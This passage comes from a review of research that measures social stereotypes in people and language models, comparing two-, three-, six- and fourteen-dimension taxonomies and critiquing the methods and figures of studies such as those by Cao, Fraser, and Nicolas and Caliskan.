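Replication alone wouldn't answer Koch's objection about the cars, because a questionnaire that measures only two dimensions will find only two in every country. The stronger argument for the two dimensions is that scores on them predict other things. In Fiske's account, beliefs about warmth and competence lead to emotions such as pity or envy, which lead to behaviour.

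Yzerbyt (2016), in *Intergroup stereotyping*, links these beliefs to behaviour. People actively help groups they see as warm and actively harm groups they see as cold. They passively help competent groups, for example by doing business with them, and neglect incompetent ones. Groups that people pity, such as the elderly, are seen as warm but incompetent, so they get both help and neglect. A single scale from liked to disliked would not predict that combination. Ostrow and Lopez chose the model for their audit because this link to behaviour gives a reason to expect that a stereotype in a story could lead to harm outside it.

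The other argument for using only warmth and competence is that a third dimension would add little. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* cites work by Wojciszke and colleagues in which the two dimensions accounted for almost 82% of the variance in people's overall impressions of others they knew well. However, that figure is about overall impressions of individuals, not the content of stereotypes.

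Keeping surveys short also matters less with language models than with people. Ostrow and Lopez gave their human participants a shorter list of words than the models, because people get tired of long surveys. In the regional study, a third dimension with four traits would have required only 136 more ratings per model, and the team collected over 10,000 choices from each. The remaining argument for using only two dimensions is that two numbers are easier to plot and understand than fourteen.

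### Whether the scales measure two separate things

Fiske also writes that psychologists measure the two dimensions reliably and validly. Friehs (2021), in the dissertation *On the Structural Validity, Measurement and Advanced Statistical Modelling*, supports the claim of reliability better than the claim of validity. Friehs and several colleagues re-analysed data from published studies that had used English Warmth and Competence scales. On average the scales were acceptably reliable, meaning that answers to the words within a scale were consistent with each other. But a consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing, or a mixture of things.

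To check for this, Friehs and her colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers fit a structure that the researcher has specified in advance. In their structure, "friendly" and "sincere" reflect Warmth, and "capable" and "intelligent" reflect Competence. About two thirds of the scales didn't fit. Only about 11% met the conditions for comparing averages between groups, which require each word to relate to its dimension in the same way for every group. If "confident" is a sign of competence in a doctor but of arrogance in a politician, a difference between their average scores is hard to interpret. Comparing averages is the most common use of these scales, and placing groups on a plane is a way of doing it. A re-analysis of German data gave almost identical results.

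The fit may be poor because people's answers partly reflect how much they like a group overall. *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* proposes a model in which every word measures a general evaluation as well as its own dimension. The words may also have been poorly chosen. When Friehs and her colleagues developed new scales specifically for occupations and tested them more carefully, the expected two dimensions did appear. The re-analyses therefore count more against the usual questionnaires than against Warmth and Competence themselves. They also don't show how many dimensions a failing scale measures, which could be one or three.

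The studies of language models took their words from these questionnaires. In response to the criticism, Ostrow and Lopez repeated their rating analysis using only words that an independent review had found to be valid, and the results hardly changed. This gives more confidence in the order of the groups, but it doesn't test whether the words form two dimensions. Friehs's test relies on differences between people who rate the same group, and asking a language model the same question ten times isn't equivalent to asking ten people. Researchers could instead compare groups, checking whether the regions that a model rates as ambitious are also the ones it rates as diligent. Di and colleagues average those two traits into a single Competence score. The negative correlations show that this score differs from the Warmth score, but not that the four traits inside it form one dimension.

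## Language models measured on three and on six dimensions

A questionnaire about Warmth and Competence can't show whether a model associates farmers with conservatism or CEOs with wealth. Two research teams therefore borrowed longer lists of dimensions from psychology. One used the three dimensions of Koch's ABC model (Agency, Beliefs and Communion), and the other used six (the four facets of Warmth and Competence, plus Status and Beliefs). Both teams tested models that are long out of date, so their work matters mostly for its methods and its findings on the extra dimensions.

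### Sixteen pairs of opposite traits

*Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) uses 16 pairs of opposite traits from the ABC model. Six pairs are about Agency, such as powerless–powerful and poor–wealthy, six are about Communion, such as cold–warm and dishonest–sincere, and four are about Beliefs. The paper tests BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that predict a missing word in a sentence rather than hold a conversation.

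To test whether such a model associates "powerful" with men, researchers usually take the probability of "powerful" in "Men are ___" and divide it by the probability of the same word when "men" is hidden too. They divide because some words are likely after any group. If "powerful" has a probability of 0.2% after "men" and 0.1% after a blank, the model associates it with men.

The team thought that this still misses something. A model may give "competent" a low probability for blind people and "kind" an equally low one for men. It has probably seen far fewer sentences about blind people, though, so a few new examples might be enough to change the first prediction and not the second. Their sensitivity test measures how much the model would have to change. The last layer of the model is a table of weights, A, which turns the model's internal state, h, into a score for every word in the vocabulary.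 The test finds the smallest change to A that would make the trait the highest-scoring word, by a fixed margin. If Δ is the size of that change, then

association = −log(Δ with the group named ÷ Δ with the group hidden)

For example, if "powerful" needs a change of 2 when the sentence is about men and 4 when the group is hidden, the association is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. It is positive because "powerful" needs a smaller change when the sentence is about men. The score for a pair of opposite traits is the association with one minus the association with the other.

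For comparison, the team asked people how American society views 25 groups. Participants rated each group from 0 to 100 on a slider for each pair. The team kept only the answers of the 133 participants, out of 247, who passed its quality checks.

RoBERTa with the sensitivity test matched people's judgments best, but the agreement was modest. The team measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.199, so the model's ranking matched people's on about 60% of comparisons, where random scores would match on 50%. Cao and colleagues call this moderate, although the scale they cite starts "moderate" at 0.20. They also chose the wording of the test sentences to suit four of the groups, and without those four tau falls to 0.174. The simpler probability method did nearly as well (0.175)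 once the team corrected it for words that the model splits into parts.

Another measure was how often people and the model put a group on the same side of the midpoint, counting only the three traits the model associated most strongly with the group and the three at the other extreme. They agreed in 65% of cases, against 50% for random scores. Agreement also varied a lot between groups, with a tau of 0.70 for elderly people, 0.08 for women and −0.08 for Mormons.

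### What Beliefs added

The team reported agreement for all 16 pairs together, so we don't know whether the models did better or worse on Beliefs than on the other dimensions. The human ratings do show that the four Beliefs pairs carry information that Warmth and Competence would miss. These are the average ratings by white participants, rounded to whole numbers, where 0 means the first trait and 100 the second:

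| Group | Traditional–modern | Religious–science-oriented | Conventional–alternative | Conservative–liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 60 | 55 | 62 |
| Men | 53 | 56 | 47 | 41 |
| White people | 61 | 53 | 47 | 43 |
| Black people | 32 | 27 | 44 | 57 |

Women and men are 21 points apart on conservative–liberal, compared with under 12 on cold–warm. Beliefs also isn't a single dimension in these ratings. Participants thought society sees Black people as more religious and traditional than white people, but also as more liberal. Averaging the four pairs would partly cancel out these differences, as happened with "religious" and "liberal" in the description of Christians. The figures are rough, since only about twenty people rated each group and little more than half of them were white.

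Political labels also seem to influence RoBERTa's trait scores more than some other labels do. When the team combined two labels, as in "Democrat mechanic", the scores for the combination tended to be closer to those for the political label than to those for a nationality, disability or socio-economic label. Age and religion labels had more influence than political ones. But these comparisons only show which label has more influence, and a political label could affect the Agency and Communion scores as much as the Beliefs scores.

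Cao and colleagues argue that the 16 pairs cover most stereotypes, because Koch's team chose them using data from many groups. They concede that the traits are abstract and miss specific stereotypes such as the "angry Black woman". The claim about coverage looks too strong given what people write when they can choose their own words. None of the pairs is about health, for example, even though the study included blind and autistic people.

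### Scoring a sentence on a chosen axis

Scoring single adjectives doesn't help with a model that writes whole sentences. For those, researchers can use a projection, which turns the embedding of any text into a score on an axis between two opposites. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* used this method to place words on the Warmth-Competence plane. The researcher picks some words for each end of the axis, averages their embeddings, and subtracts:

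axis = average embedding of the high end − average embedding of the low end

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. If the texts for "friendly" and "sociable" average (0.7, 0.5), and those for "unfriendly" and "antisocial" average (−0.5, 0.5), the difference is (1.2, 0). The second number is the same in both averages, perhaps because it reflects something all four texts share, such as being about personality. The Sociability axis therefore runs along the first number, and a new sentence with the embedding (0.5, 0.7) scores 0.5.

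With several axes, the calculation also has to correct for their overlap, since texts about dishonest people often resemble texts about unfriendly people. It uses a matrix inversion to find the combination of axes that best reproduces the sentence's embedding. This prevents a sentence from getting a low Sociability score merely because it is about dishonesty.

Fraser and colleagues used this method with six axes. For each end of an axis, they put two adjectives into the sentence "These people are always ___". The high-end adjectives came from the 2022 rating scales, and the low-end ones were their opposites. They first condensed each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 30. As a check, they scored words from the stereotype dictionaries, and 95% landed on the correct side of their axis. They also replaced each group's name with "these people", because "Nurses are smart" and "Scientists are smart"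 could otherwise get different scores just from the embedding model's own associations with nurses and scientists.

A projection gives every text a score on every axis, even axes unrelated to the text. A score near zero on a friendliness axis can mean that a sentence describes people as neither friendly nor unfriendly, or that it is about something else, such as their clothes. Like a questionnaire, the method can only measure the dimensions the researcher has chosen.

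### Ten occupations in five kinds of data

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary text gives the same picture of a group as a rating scale. They compared five sources on politicians, teachers, CEOs, scientists, bankers, accountants, engineers, farmers, lawyers and nurses. Two were the ratings and the free descriptions from the 2022 human study. The third was StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical sentences written by online workers, with about 55 per occupation. The fourth was the September 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it for adjectives, stereotypes and beliefs that North Americans hold about each occupation, and got about 81 sentences per group.

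The last source was Twitter. The team collected nearly 119,000 tweets per occupation that contained a phrase like "nurses are", then kept the roughly 2,800 in which users in the United States and Canada described the whole group with an adjective. For example, it kept "Nurses are angry" but excluded "Nurses are going to go on strike".

The table shows how well the order of the ten occupations in the texts matched their order on the rating scales, and how often the texts were about each dimension.

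| Dimension | Rank correlation with the scales | How often the texts were about it |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Above 0.5 in every text source | Often, especially for politicians |
| Status | Above 0.5 in every text source | Mostly for CEOs, bankers and lawyers |
| Sociability | 0.56 for ChatGPT, 0.43 for StereoSet, negative for tweets | Most for nurses |
| Ability | Higher than Assertiveness, except in StereoSet | Often, for most occupations |
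| Assertiveness | 0.53 for the free descriptions | Seldom |
| Beliefs | Moderate in every source, best of the full-sentence sources in ChatGPT | Very seldom |

With only ten occupations, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so ChatGPT's 0.56 for Sociability could be chance. The content of the tweets explains their negative correlation. They date from 2022, and many that scored low on Sociability for nurses were about exhaustion during the pandemic rather than how sociable people think nurses are. Others were probably sarcastic, like one that called accountants "super fun haha".

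Farmers scored 0.63 on the Beliefs scale, where 1 is the most conservative and traditional. This was the highest score of any occupation, while scientists scored −0.19. Yet few texts mentioned beliefs, even texts about farmers. People apparently hold this stereotype without often putting it into words, so a study that kept only the dimensions people mention often would drop Beliefs, even though it clearly separates farmers from scientists.

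The team's measure of prevalence may exaggerate how rare Beliefs is. It counted a text as about a dimension only if the text scored at least 0.5 in either direction. A mildly conservative description could fall below that threshold, so the measure mixes how often a topic comes up with how strongly worded the descriptions are.

The average scale ratings that Fraser and colleagues publish suggest that some of the six dimensions reproduce differences that two would miss. Teachers and CEOs have almost the same Ability (0.46 and 0.50) but opposite Status (−0.30 and 0.73). Across the ten occupations, Ability and Status correlate at about −0.10, whereas perceived competence and perceived status correlated at 0.98 in the 2002 study of undergraduates. Status and Assertiveness, however, correlate at about 0.84. By the earlier formula, one dimension would reproduce 92% of the combined variance of those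 two, so for these occupations Status adds little to Assertiveness but a lot to Ability. Ability and Assertiveness are almost unrelated (−0.08), even though both are supposed to be facets of Competence. Ten groups are too few to settle the matter, and all of them are occupations, but averaging Ability and Assertiveness would clearly lose information here.

### Nurses as women and engineers as nerds

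To see what the scores left out, the team grouped similar texts into topics and looked at those that didn't match any strongly rated dimension of the occupation. Several topics were about gender, with texts that described nurses as women, often sexualised ones, and scientists as men. Other topics were about appearance, such as bankers in expensive suits, or included texts that called engineers "nerds" and "geeks". StereoSet and the tweets also contained the antisemitic stereotype that bankers are Jewish.

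Some of this fell outside the six dimensions only because of how the team selected topics. The team counted a dimension as relevant to an occupation if its average rating was at least 0.5 in either direction. Scientists (0.04) and engineers (0.15) were close to neutral on Sociability, so the team set aside texts about their social awkwardness, even though these could count as low Sociability. The examples about gender, clothing and religious identity are stronger evidence of content outside the six dimensions, because no threshold would place them within the six.

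Even texts that fit a dimension differed in ways that a score doesn't capture. Scientists, CEOs and nurses all rated high on Ability, but people described the scientists as observant, the CEOs as cunning and the nurses as caring.

Fraser and colleagues argue that many of the stereotypes outside the six dimensions are more harmful than those inside them. For example, scientists rate high on Ability and fairly high on Morality, and it is hard to see why a campaign would counter that by presenting an incompetent, dishonest scientist. But challenging the belief that scientists are awkward men might bring more women into science. The team relied on examples and did not measure harm, but their argument is a good reason not to drop a dimension merely because few answers are about it.

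The team also found that neither the rating scales nor ChatGPT's answers clearly conveyed the most offensive stereotypes. The stereotype about Jewish bankers did not appear among ChatGPT's topics, and its answers described stereotypes about scientists and gender only as having existed historically. If a model avoids certain topics, its free answers may appear to have fewer dimensions than the associations it has learned.

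### Axes inside the models

One way around this is to project a model's own embeddings instead of the text it writes. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024) did this for twelve open models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*. They used seven axes because they split Beliefs into politics and religion, and they tested the axes by checking whether new dictionary words fell on the correct side.

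Llama 3 8B got 87% of Morality words right but only 66% of Sociability words, and the team concluded that Morality is the easiest dimension for models and Sociability the hardest. However, about 76% of the Morality words were negative, so a model that called every word immoral would score 76%. Always giving the more common answer for Sociability would score only 55%. Llama beat these baselines by about eleven points in both cases. The problem is clearest for Religion, where only six of roughly 150 test words were non-religious, so a model could match Gemma 2B's 96% by calling every word religious.

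The team then compared 100 typically female names with 100 typically male ones. Female names scored higher on Sociability in ten of the twelve models and on Morality in eleven, while male names scored higher on Ability in nine and on Assertiveness in seven. The other axes added less. Male names scored higher on Status in six models and were associated with more traditional politics in six, and there was no trend for religion. Schuster and colleagues found gender bias clearest on the two broad dimensions and recommend starting with those. They point out that the broad axes are also measured with more words, which makes the measurements steadier, so the result doesn't prove that the narrower dimensions matter less. The comparison also covers only gender, and politics or religion might well matter more for names associated with nationalities.

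### Newer models on three dimensions

Studies of more recent models have mostly gone back to fewer dimensions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, tested eight models on Competence, Sociability and Morality, which splits Warmth but not Competence. They gave a model two labels, such as "young" and "old", and ten words, and asked it to match each word to one of the labels. The score is 1 if all the favourable words go to the group that the researchers consider advantaged and all the unfavourable ones to the other group, and −1 if it's the other way round. These are the averages for the six models that gave the most usable answers:

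| Model | Competence | Sociability | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.006 | 0.415 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.057 | 0.367 | −0.012 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.063 | 0.341 | 0.072 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.246 | 0.320 | 0.085 |
| GPT-4o | −0.067 | 0.275 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.098 | 0.246 | 0.065 |

The paper's discussion describes Claude's Sociability score as close to zero, but its results list 0.415, the highest of all. Sociability and Morality differ in all of these models, so a combined Warmth score would misrepresent both. Claude's would be about 0.2.

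The Competence scores average close to zero, but most individual scores must be near −1 or 1, because the standard deviations are around 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. The models usually gave nearly all the competent words to one group, but it was the "advantaged" group only about half the time. Li and colleagues averaged over race, gender, disability, weight, age and mental health, and counted women as advantaged over men. A model that associates competence with men and with Americans would get a negative score for gender and a positive one for race, and the two could cancel out. Sociability may also differ from the other dimensions because the unsociable words included "quiet" and "independent", which are much milder than "corrupt" or "incompetent".

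Even current models are unreliable at scoring a single sentence on three dimensions. In the dataset by Ayesh and colleagues, one post attacking Hillary Clinton for lying and hiding her emails has scores of −3 for trust, −2 for sociability and +2 for competence, so one overall score would be badly wrong. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5.2 matched people's scores exactly for 41% of the posts on trust, 31% on sociability and 28% on competence. It came within one point for 87%, 83% and 73%, so averages over many sentences should be more dependable than any single score.

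The study of Chinese regions by Di and colleagues cites the four facets and collected the ratings needed to report them separately, but it reports only Warmth and Competence. Its ratings of individual traits suggest that this hides some differences. Averaged over the six models, the standard deviation across regions was 0.74 for ambition, 0.62 for capability, 0.53 for sociability, 0.49 for diligence and 0.35 for trustworthiness. The ratings therefore varied about twice as much on ambition as on trustworthiness. Because of these differences in variation, a region's Competence score depends more on ambition than on diligence, and its Warmth score depends more on sociability than on trustworthiness.

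## Fourteen dimensions from 87 social categories in four language models

Nicolas and Caliskan let language models answer freely and sorted the answers by topic, instead of scoring the models on axes picked in advance. Nicolas and his colleagues had done the same with people's answers in 2022. Nicolas and Caliskan's 2024 preprint covers ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (2025), they added ChatGPT 4.5, asked for "personal" stereotypes as well as cultural ones, and compared the answers with stories about the same groups.

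### Fifty words for each of 1,366 terms

The 87 social categories are the ones that people described in the later human studies. They range from women, Hindus and the unemployed to hackers, goths and the home-schooled. Nicolas and Caliskan used 1,366 terms for these categories, or about 16 per category. For example, "wealthy" and "millionaire" both stand for the rich. If a model has an unusual association with one term, the others dilute it.

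The researchers first told each model to answer as most people in American society would. They then asked for 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe the group. People in such studies usually give one to ten answers, but the researchers wanted a longer list to get a fuller picture of each model's associations. The models often stopped before 50, and some answers were phrases, such as "skilled in problem-solving".

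The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 where they could. At that setting a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so they used one list per term.

The researchers deleted repeated words within each list and any warnings about bias that the models had added. ChatGPT returned no list for terms it described as not commonly used in American society, such as "mahanaya" (probably a misspelling of Mahayana, a branch of Buddhism). For one category, Black people, ChatGPT gave only warnings, so its results cover 86 categories. Losing one category in 87 barely changes the averages, but it leaves the study with no data on ChatGPT's stereotypes of Black people, which would certainly matter in an audit.

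### Why 59 clusters became fourteen dimensions

ChatGPT's lists contained 5,871 distinct answers. To find out what they were about without using a prepared list of dimensions, Nicolas and Caliskan turned each answer into an embedding and grouped the embeddings with k-means. They made the embeddings with a separate model, SBERT, so that ChatGPT's own associations would not affect the grouping. K-means starts with a set number of provisional cluster centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.

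The researcher has to tell k-means how many clusters to make. Nicolas and Caliskan tried every number from 2 to 60 and used various statistics to measure how well the clusters fitted the data. Six of the statistics were best with 2 clusters and five were best with 59. Nicolas and Caliskan chose 59 to capture more of the variety in the answers.

The statistics are split between 2 and 59, so the data probably have no single natural number of clusters. Because 59 is just below the maximum tested, a wider search might have produced an even higher number. Choosing 2 would not have shown that the clusters were Warmth and Competence, since two clusters could just as easily separate favourable words from unfavourable ones.

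To label the clusters, the researchers looked at the most typical answers in each. These are some of their examples:

| Dimension | Cluster label | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Malicious | malicious, nasty, villainous |
| Ability | Analytical | analytical thinker, skilled in critical thinking |
| Beliefs | Religion | religious, non-devout, bible-believing |
| Status | Wealth | opulent, luxury-oriented, well-heeled |
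| Health | Low health | health problem, wheelchair-bound |
| Appearance | Body properties | puffy, flabby, chubby |
| Geography | Nationalities | Slovenian, Croatian, Ukrainian |

The religion cluster contains opposites, "religious" and "non-devout", while the typical answers in the first cluster are all about being immoral. A dimension can therefore span one cluster or several, which is one reason 59 clusters can reduce to far fewer dimensions. Two clusters grouped words by form rather than by topic, such as words starting with "un", and nine mixed several kinds of content. The researchers point out that a phrase's length or punctuation can also affect its embedding.

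The clustering shows that ChatGPT's answers include topics, such as nationality and health, that Warmth and Competence do not cover. Repeating the analysis with Llama 3's answers produced the same kinds of topics, both with SBERT's embeddings and with Llama 3's own. The researchers, not the algorithm, arrived at the number fourteen by interpreting the clusters and drawing on existing dictionaries, which largely matched what they found.

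The clustering also used only the words, without the groups they described, so it can show what kinds of things the model mentions but not which of them distinguish one group from another.

### How much the dictionaries matched

For their main results, the researchers looked up every answer in the dictionaries from the human research, which had grown to more than 15,700 terms. The fourteen dimensions covered 93.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 94.3% of Llama 3's and 88.4% of Mixtral's. The remaining answers were mostly one-off words, names and other information that didn't describe a trait.

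The four facets of Warmth and Competence covered much less, about 54% for ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% for Llama 3. Nicolas and Caliskan don't report what the six dimensions of the earlier studies would cover, but their other figures set limits on it. In ChatGPT's lists, the prevalences of the eight categories outside the six add up to 28.8%. Dropping those eight can't remove more than that, so the six must cover at least 64.7% of the answers. In the other direction, Status and Beliefs have a combined prevalence of 19.6%, so adding them to the four facets can't raise coverage above about 74%. The same calculation for the other models gives these ranges:

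| Model | Warmth and Competence | With Status and Beliefs | All fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 54% | 65–74% | 93.5% |
| Mixtral | 54% | 55–71% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3 | 63% | 67–76% | 94.3% |

The eight further categories therefore add at least 17 percentage points in every model. One of them, the catch-all "Other", accounts for only about 3% to 4% of answers. Six dimensions are too few to classify these models' answers about groups.

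### Nearly the same topics as people

The next table shows how common each dimension is, as a percentage of answers averaged across categories. The figures for people come from 797 participants who described the same categories in the third human study and a repeat of it.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Morality | 15.8 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
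| Sociability | 15.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 17.6 |
| Assertiveness | 14.2 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Status | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Appearance | 8.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Emotion | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Beliefs | 6.9 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Deviance | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Health | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Occupation | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Other | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Social groups | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
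| Geography | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Correlation with people | – | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The correlations are very high, though each one compares only fourteen averages. They are still between 0.84 and 0.90 when calculated from the same averages without the four facets, so they don't just reflect that those facets are common everywhere and the other ten categories are rare. Some of the agreement probably comes from the method, because the researchers used the same dictionaries for people and models, and a long dictionary, such as the one for Morality, will match more words in almost any text.

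The eight most common dimensions are the same in all four columns: Status, Beliefs, Appearance, Emotion and the four facets. Below them the order varies by model. Occupation, for example, is ninth for Mixtral but second to last for Llama 3. The six least common categories in ChatGPT's lists don't differ significantly from one another in prevalence, so their exact ranking means little.

Nicolas and Caliskan stress that even the rare dimensions are significantly prevalent. But with up to 50 answers for each of 1,366 terms, a dimension can be statistically significant and still tiny. In Llama 3, geography is significant with 1.2% of the answers. Significance shows that such content exists, but researchers still have to decide whether 1% of the answers is enough to count as a separate dimension.

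The models differed from people on some facets. Llama 3 produced far more words about morality than people did, and all three models produced more about assertiveness. ChatGPT's lists contained less about sociability than people's answers, and the table understates the gap. People gave only three answers per group, so it would be fairer to compare them with the start of ChatGPT's lists, where sociability comes up about half as often as in people's answers. Only 7.8% of ChatGPT's first answers were about sociability, compared with 17.5% of its fiftieth answers.

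Other dimensions shifted less over the list. Ability, Status, Beliefs and Social groups became less common, while Morality, Assertiveness and Emotion became more common. People's lists show a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that asking for fewer than 50 answers would change the overall results little, except for Sociability. The exception matters because a chatbot that describes a group in one sentence will probably use the kind of words that come first in its lists.

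### A different tone

The models resemble people much less in how they describe groups on each dimension. The next table shows the average direction for the eight dimensions where the researchers measured it. On Beliefs, high means conservative or religious.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
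| Status | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Beliefs | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Deviance | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Health | −0.75 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Correlation with people | – | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Most of the disagreement comes from Deviance. When people mentioned how usual or unusual a group is, they mostly described it as ordinary, whereas the models mostly described it as unusual. "Unique" and "weird" both count as high Deviance, so the models' descriptions could be flattering or insulting. Without Deviance, the correlations rise to between 0.85 and 0.93, so the models' descriptions match people's fairly well in which of the other seven dimensions lean high and which lean low, even though ChatGPT and Mixtral describe groups' ability, sociability and morality more favorably than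 people do.

The flattery shows more directly in the valence of the answers, which averaged 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral and was positive on all fourteen dimensions for both. Llama 3's overall average was −0.03, not significantly different from neutral. People's averages by dimension ranged from −0.31 for Health to 0.14 for Ability. The models' ordering of the dimensions by valence correlated only weakly with people's (0.23 for ChatGPT, 0.27 for Mixtral and 0.11 for Llama 3).

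Llama 3 was the only base model of the three, meaning that it had learned to continue text but had no further training to behave as a chatbot. Because that further training usually discourages offensive answers, Nicolas and Caliskan had predicted that Llama 3 would be more negative than the other two models. They suggest that training on human feedback made the other two more positive than the text they had learned from.

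The explanation is plausible, but other differences between the models could also account for the result. Llama 3 comes from a different company than ChatGPT or Mixtral and was trained on different data. The researchers also reworded its prompt, because a base model completes sentences instead of answering questions. Comparing the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3 on the same lists would have been a better test. The researchers had both versions, but used the chatbot version only to rate how favourably society views each group.

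The more negative model's answers still covered roughly the same topics. Its prevalences correlated with people's about as well as ChatGPT's did, and the fourteen dimensions covered slightly more of its answers. If chatbot training explains the difference in tone, it seems to have made the stereotypes more positive without changing their topics much. An audit that measured only valence would show a large difference between Llama 3 and Mixtral but not how much their content has in common.

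Direction and valence can also have opposite signs within a single dimension. ChatGPT's words about health were mostly at the unhealthy end, with a direction of −0.40, yet their average valence was positive, at 0.18. This can happen when a few strongly positive words outweigh a larger number of mildly negative ones. For example, if seven of ten words are at the low end with a valence of −0.1 each, and the other three are at the high end with a valence of 0.8 each, the average direction is −0.4 and the average valence is 0.17.

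### Women and men, gay and straight, poor and rich

Averages over 87 categories hide most of what makes each stereotype distinctive. Nicolas and Caliskan illustrate this with a few of ChatGPT's profiles.

ChatGPT described women more often in terms of sociability and men more often in terms of assertiveness. The direction was similar for both, so a rating scale might have shown little difference. For gay people, an unusually large share of the words named other social groups. Many of the words for heterosexuals, such as "average" and "normal", were about not being deviant. People had used similar words in the study by Ostrow and Lopez. ChatGPT used many words about emotion for poor people and described them more negatively than the rich on most dimensions.

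The difference between women and men is a good reason to measure prevalence, but an audit could have found it with only two dimensions, by counting words about Warmth and words about Competence. The contrast between gay and straight people is a better argument for the longer taxonomy. "Normal" and the names of other social groups don't describe how warm or competent someone is, and a questionnaire on six dimensions would have missed them too. The same is true of the words about poor people's emotions.

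It is harder to tell from the averages how common such cases are. Health, for instance, makes up 3.6% of ChatGPT's answers. That could mean that nearly every category gets a word or two about health. It could also mean that health accounts for about 62% of the words for five categories, perhaps blind, disabled, mentally handicapped and obese people and drug addicts, and none of the words for the other 81. Health would then be irrelevant to most groups but indispensable for describing a few. This second case is probably closer to the truth, given how unevenly the four facets covered stereotypes about Southern Italians and about autism.

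The averages also depend on which categories are on the list. Fourteen of the 87 are religious (Atheists, Buddhists, Catholics, Christians, Hindus, Jewish people, Muslims and the religious) or political (Conservatives, Democrats, Independents, Liberals, Libertarians and Republicans). Words about beliefs are bound to be common for these groups, which raises the average for Beliefs. In the study of ten occupations, few texts mentioned beliefs. A list with more illnesses and fewer religions would move Health up the table and Beliefs down.

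The comparison is fair in that people and models described the same 87 categories, but such a broad list may make them match more closely than a narrower one would. If both mention religion when the group is a religion and wealth when the group is the rich, their average prevalences will agree, even if they describe Catholics or millionaires differently. A stricter test would compare people's and models' profiles separately for each category, such as nurses or immigrants.

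### Personal stereotypes, stories and a slightly different fourteen

The preprint asked models what most Americans think. A model could answer by repeating what it has read about stereotypes, as a sociology textbook does, without relying on those associations in other tasks. Nicolas and Caliskan chose this wording to match human surveys, which often ask about society's views because people are reluctant to admit their own. They also thought the wording might make little difference to a model. In their other 2024 paper, on direction and representativeness, they had some preliminary evidence that changing it left at least some properties of the stereotypes unchanged.

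The 2025 version tested this by asking for personal stereotypes too. The two kinds of prompt produced highly overlapping sets of dimensions, as did the four models, although some dimensions came up more often with one prompt or model than with another. The taxonomy therefore doesn't seem to depend on one way of asking. The overlap between prompts is weaker evidence about what the models "believe", because a language model may treat the two questions as nearly the same.

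The storytelling check is more useful against the objection that the lists are only textbook knowledge. Nicolas and Caliskan report that the lists predicted what the models produced in unrelated tasks, such as telling stories about the same groups. If the objection were right, there would be less reason to expect the same content in stories, because the models weren't asked for stereotypes there.

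The 2025 version still has fourteen dimensions, but it drops the catch-all "Other" and makes Family, which used to be part of it, a separate dimension. One of the preprint's analyses keeps both, which makes fifteen. These changes don't affect the main finding, since family and culture had already appeared as separate clusters in 2024. The repeated count of fourteen across papers isn't independent confirmation, because the same researchers made similar decisions about what to merge.

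### Which models the figures describe

The three coverage figures are for models that are now several generations old. The ChatGPT figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo as of 30 July 2024, when the free version of ChatGPT still used it. The Llama 3 figure is for the small 8-billion-parameter version, and the Mixtral figure is for Mixtral 8x7B. ChatGPT 4.5, the newest model in either version of the study, is also well behind the models of 2026. All the prompts were in English and about American society.

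No study appears to have published a comparable coverage figure for a model released in 2026. Caliskan's publication list, which includes papers accepted for conferences in late 2026, has no follow-up study applying the taxonomy to newer models. Other researchers have tested newer models, but their methods can't produce such a figure. Di and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in their study of Chinese regions, but had them rate eight traits, so there were no free-text answers to match against a dictionary. *StereoTales* (2026) lets models write stories freely, using scenarios such as a family dinner or a cooking class, and records 19 demographic attributes of the characters, such as their professional field, each from a fixed list of values. This can show which attributes occur together in the stories, but not what share of all the characteristics in them a taxonomy would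 cover.

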